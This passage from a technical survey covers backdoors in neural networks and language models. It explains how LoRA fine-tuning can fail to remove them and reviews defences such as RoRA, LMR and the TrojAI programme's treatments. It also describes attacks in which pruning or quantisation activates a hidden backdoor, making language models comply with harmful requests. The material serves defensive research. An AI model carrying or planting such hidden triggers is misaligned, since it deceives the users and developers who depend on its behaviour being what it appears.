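If σ_pre = 20, σ_Δ = 0.5, ρ_bd = 0.6 and ρ_eff = 0.3, then s* = 2 × 40 = 80. Scaling factors are usually around 1 or 2, so ordinary LoRA would be far below the threshold. Changing the update's direction so that ρ_eff rises to 0.8 lowers s* to 30.

The proposition needs one correction. Luong and Chen assume that the backdoor's strength is at least ρ_bd, but the threshold guarantees success only if the strength is at most ρ_bd, because a stronger backdoor would need a larger s.

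In BERT and the similar model RoBERTa, σ_Δ was far below σ_pre in every layer. When the researchers scaled up a finished LoRA update in a LLaMA model, attack success stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as the theory predicts. But at s = 128, clean accuracy fell too, so scaling alone isn't a good remedy.

#### RoRA

Luong and Chen's remedy, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways. During training, it randomly switches off parts of the original weights, which forces the update to learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap between the update and the original weights' singular directions. After training, it sets s = σ_pre/σ_Δ in each layer, which makes the update as strong as the original weights. In the example, this gives s = 40, which is enough when s* is 30 but not when s* is 80.

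The table shows attack success rates on two tasks, judging whether film reviews are positive (SST-2) and whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). The trigger is either the rare token "mn" or a fixed sentence about a 3D film.

| Model, task and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, reviews, token | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| LLaMA, reviews, token | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
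| LLaMA, grammar, token | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |
| BERT, grammar, sentence | 100% | 100% | 60.1% |
| RoBERTa, grammar, sentence | 98.3% | 99.8% | 74.9% |

RoRA did much better than LoRA and full fine-tuning in all of these cases, generally with little loss of clean accuracy. Its weak results were on the grammar task, mostly with the sentence trigger.

Most of the drop in attack success seems to come from switching off parts of the original weights. On LLaMA film reviews with the sentence trigger, this step alone cut attack success from 100% to 12.8%, while the penalty on overlap alone left it at 98.4%. These results only weakly support the claim that avoiding the original directions matters. The method can also be sensitive to its settings. In LLaMA with the token trigger, switching off 5% of the weights instead of 10% left attack success at 54%, and a defender would have needed triggered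 examples to measure the difference.

RoRA is almost the opposite of spectral pruning, because it adds strong directions to the model instead of deleting weak ones. The original weights still respond to the trigger, but the update overrides their response. Subtracting the update restores the backdoor, and further training might also bring it back. Luong and Chen leave adaptive attackers and very large models to future work.

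### Backdoors that compression activates

Developers also prune and round weights to make models smaller. In Tanveer's tests, rounding to 4 bits stopped the planted output in every case with a recorded result. But the edits that planted the output weren't designed to withstand compression, and an attacker can design a backdoor that works only after the model is compressed.

A variant of the four-axis example shows how this is possible. Suppose the score for the attacker's class is the second output minus the fourth, and the trigger produces an input of 4 on axis 2 and 20 on axis 4. Both outputs are 20, so they cancel and the score is 0. Truncation deletes axis 4 because it has the smallest singular value, and the score rises to 20.

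*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) demonstrated backdoors in real networks that activate when the final layer's weight matrix is replaced with a truncated version. In a Tiny ImageNet classifier, reducing the number of singular values from 200 to 190 was enough to activate the backdoor. Deleting small singular values as a precaution can therefore cause harm.

The attack in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) targets language models and uses standard pruning as the trigger. Before pruning, the attacked models misbehaved about as rarely as the originals, and some looked safer. After pruning, they complied with up to 96% of harmful requests. Other versions of the attack made pruned models refuse harmless requests, with a success rate of up to 98.7%, or insert the attacker's content, with a success rate of up to 99.5%. Pruning also made some of the original models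 slightly less safe.

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR computer vision conference, 2026) lists fine-pruning, reconstructive neuron pruning and the magnitude-based pruning of Li and colleagues as ineffective against backdoors that compression activates. Two defences designed for backdoors activated by rounding work against that type, but not against ordinary backdoors or ones activated by pruning.

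Their own defence, LMR, tries to handle all three. It first trains the network to do badly on clean images and treats the class the network still favours as the attacker's target. Next, it trains the network to keep the target's score well below the best alternative on clean images of other classes, so that neither a trigger nor a small shift from compression can easily change the answer. It then prunes the final-layer inputs whose weights for the target class changed most during that training, and fine-tunes the network briefly.

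On CIFAR-10, LMR reduced the success rate of DFST, an ordinary attack, from 100% to 0.7%, while fine-pruning left it at 100%. Clean accuracy fell by two percentage points with LMR and sixteen with fine-pruning. Yang and colleagues report that LMR also works against the three compression-activated attacks they tried. One of these activates when pruning removes 30% to 90% of the weights, and their standard test removes 50%. LMR assumes an image classifier with a single target class, so it doesn't transfer directly to a language model that writes free text.

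### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors and later extended it to removal. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that complete removal is still unsolved. Treatments can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that a treated model is clean.

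The programme scored treatments by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after)/(ASR before) × (accuracy after)/(accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate. For a model without a backdoor, the first factor is 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy the model keeps. The table compares three treatments of street-sign classifiers.

| Treatment | Attack success | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
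|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning performed worst on every measure and did more harm to clean models. The report's text gives 0.94 for activation correction, while its table gives 0.97. The other numbers in that row fit 0.94 better.

The comparison makes the two other treatments look better than they are, because they come from a system that learned from 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, with examples of triggered images. A defender facing a new kind of model wouldn't have this training set. Both treatments act on each input as it arrives, so they remove nothing from the weights.

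Reese and colleagues think two forms of retraining are more promising for repairing the model itself. SEAM trains the model on random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small clean dataset. ETF-FT replaces the final layer with a fixed symmetrical one and fine-tunes everything else. Both did well on fidelity, but neither is guaranteed to remove the backdoor completely.

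Fidelity can also give the same score to treatments that differ in important ways. A treatment that reduces attack success from 100% to 20% without affecting accuracy scores 0.8, as does one that stops the attack completely but reduces accuracy by a fifth. Because fidelity uses average accuracy, losing a rare skill barely changes the score.

### What a removal test has to report

A credible test starts with a backdoor that is shown to work, and reports attack success before and after the removal attempt on enough triggered inputs. If none of 100 triggered inputs succeeds, the true rate could still be about 3%. The test should also run the same inputs through a model that never had a backdoor, because TrojAI found that clean models can have natural weaknesses that behave like triggers. A defender who plans to compress the model has to repeat the measurement on the compressed version. A test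 of spectral pruning should also compare the results with those from deleting the same number of random directions, to see whether the choice of directions mattered.

Average accuracy isn't enough to measure the damage from pruning. If a skill matters for one test question in 1,000, losing it completely lowers the average by at most 0.1 percentage points. A trial therefore needs separate scores for abilities that ordinary data rarely requires, such as refusing harmful requests, handling less common languages and expressing appropriate uncertainty. It should also include clean models, since a defender who prunes as a precaution will mostly be pruning those.

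The attacker in the test has to know the pruning rule, including its thresholds and the kind of data it uses, and be able to train against it. A rule that deletes small singular values should be tested against an attacker who puts the backdoor on a larger one, and against an attacker whose backdoor activates when the small ones are removed. Theoretical results already rule out a defence that detects every possible backdoor, so the test should measure how much attack success and clean accuracy such an attacker has to give up to survive pruning.

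Finally, the test should briefly retrain the treated model and measure attack success again, since backdoors in image networks often returned after a handful of triggered examples. As a control, a model that never had a backdoor should be retrained on the same examples for the same number of steps. If attack success rises to 80% in the treated model and 3% in the control, most of the backdoor survived the treatment.
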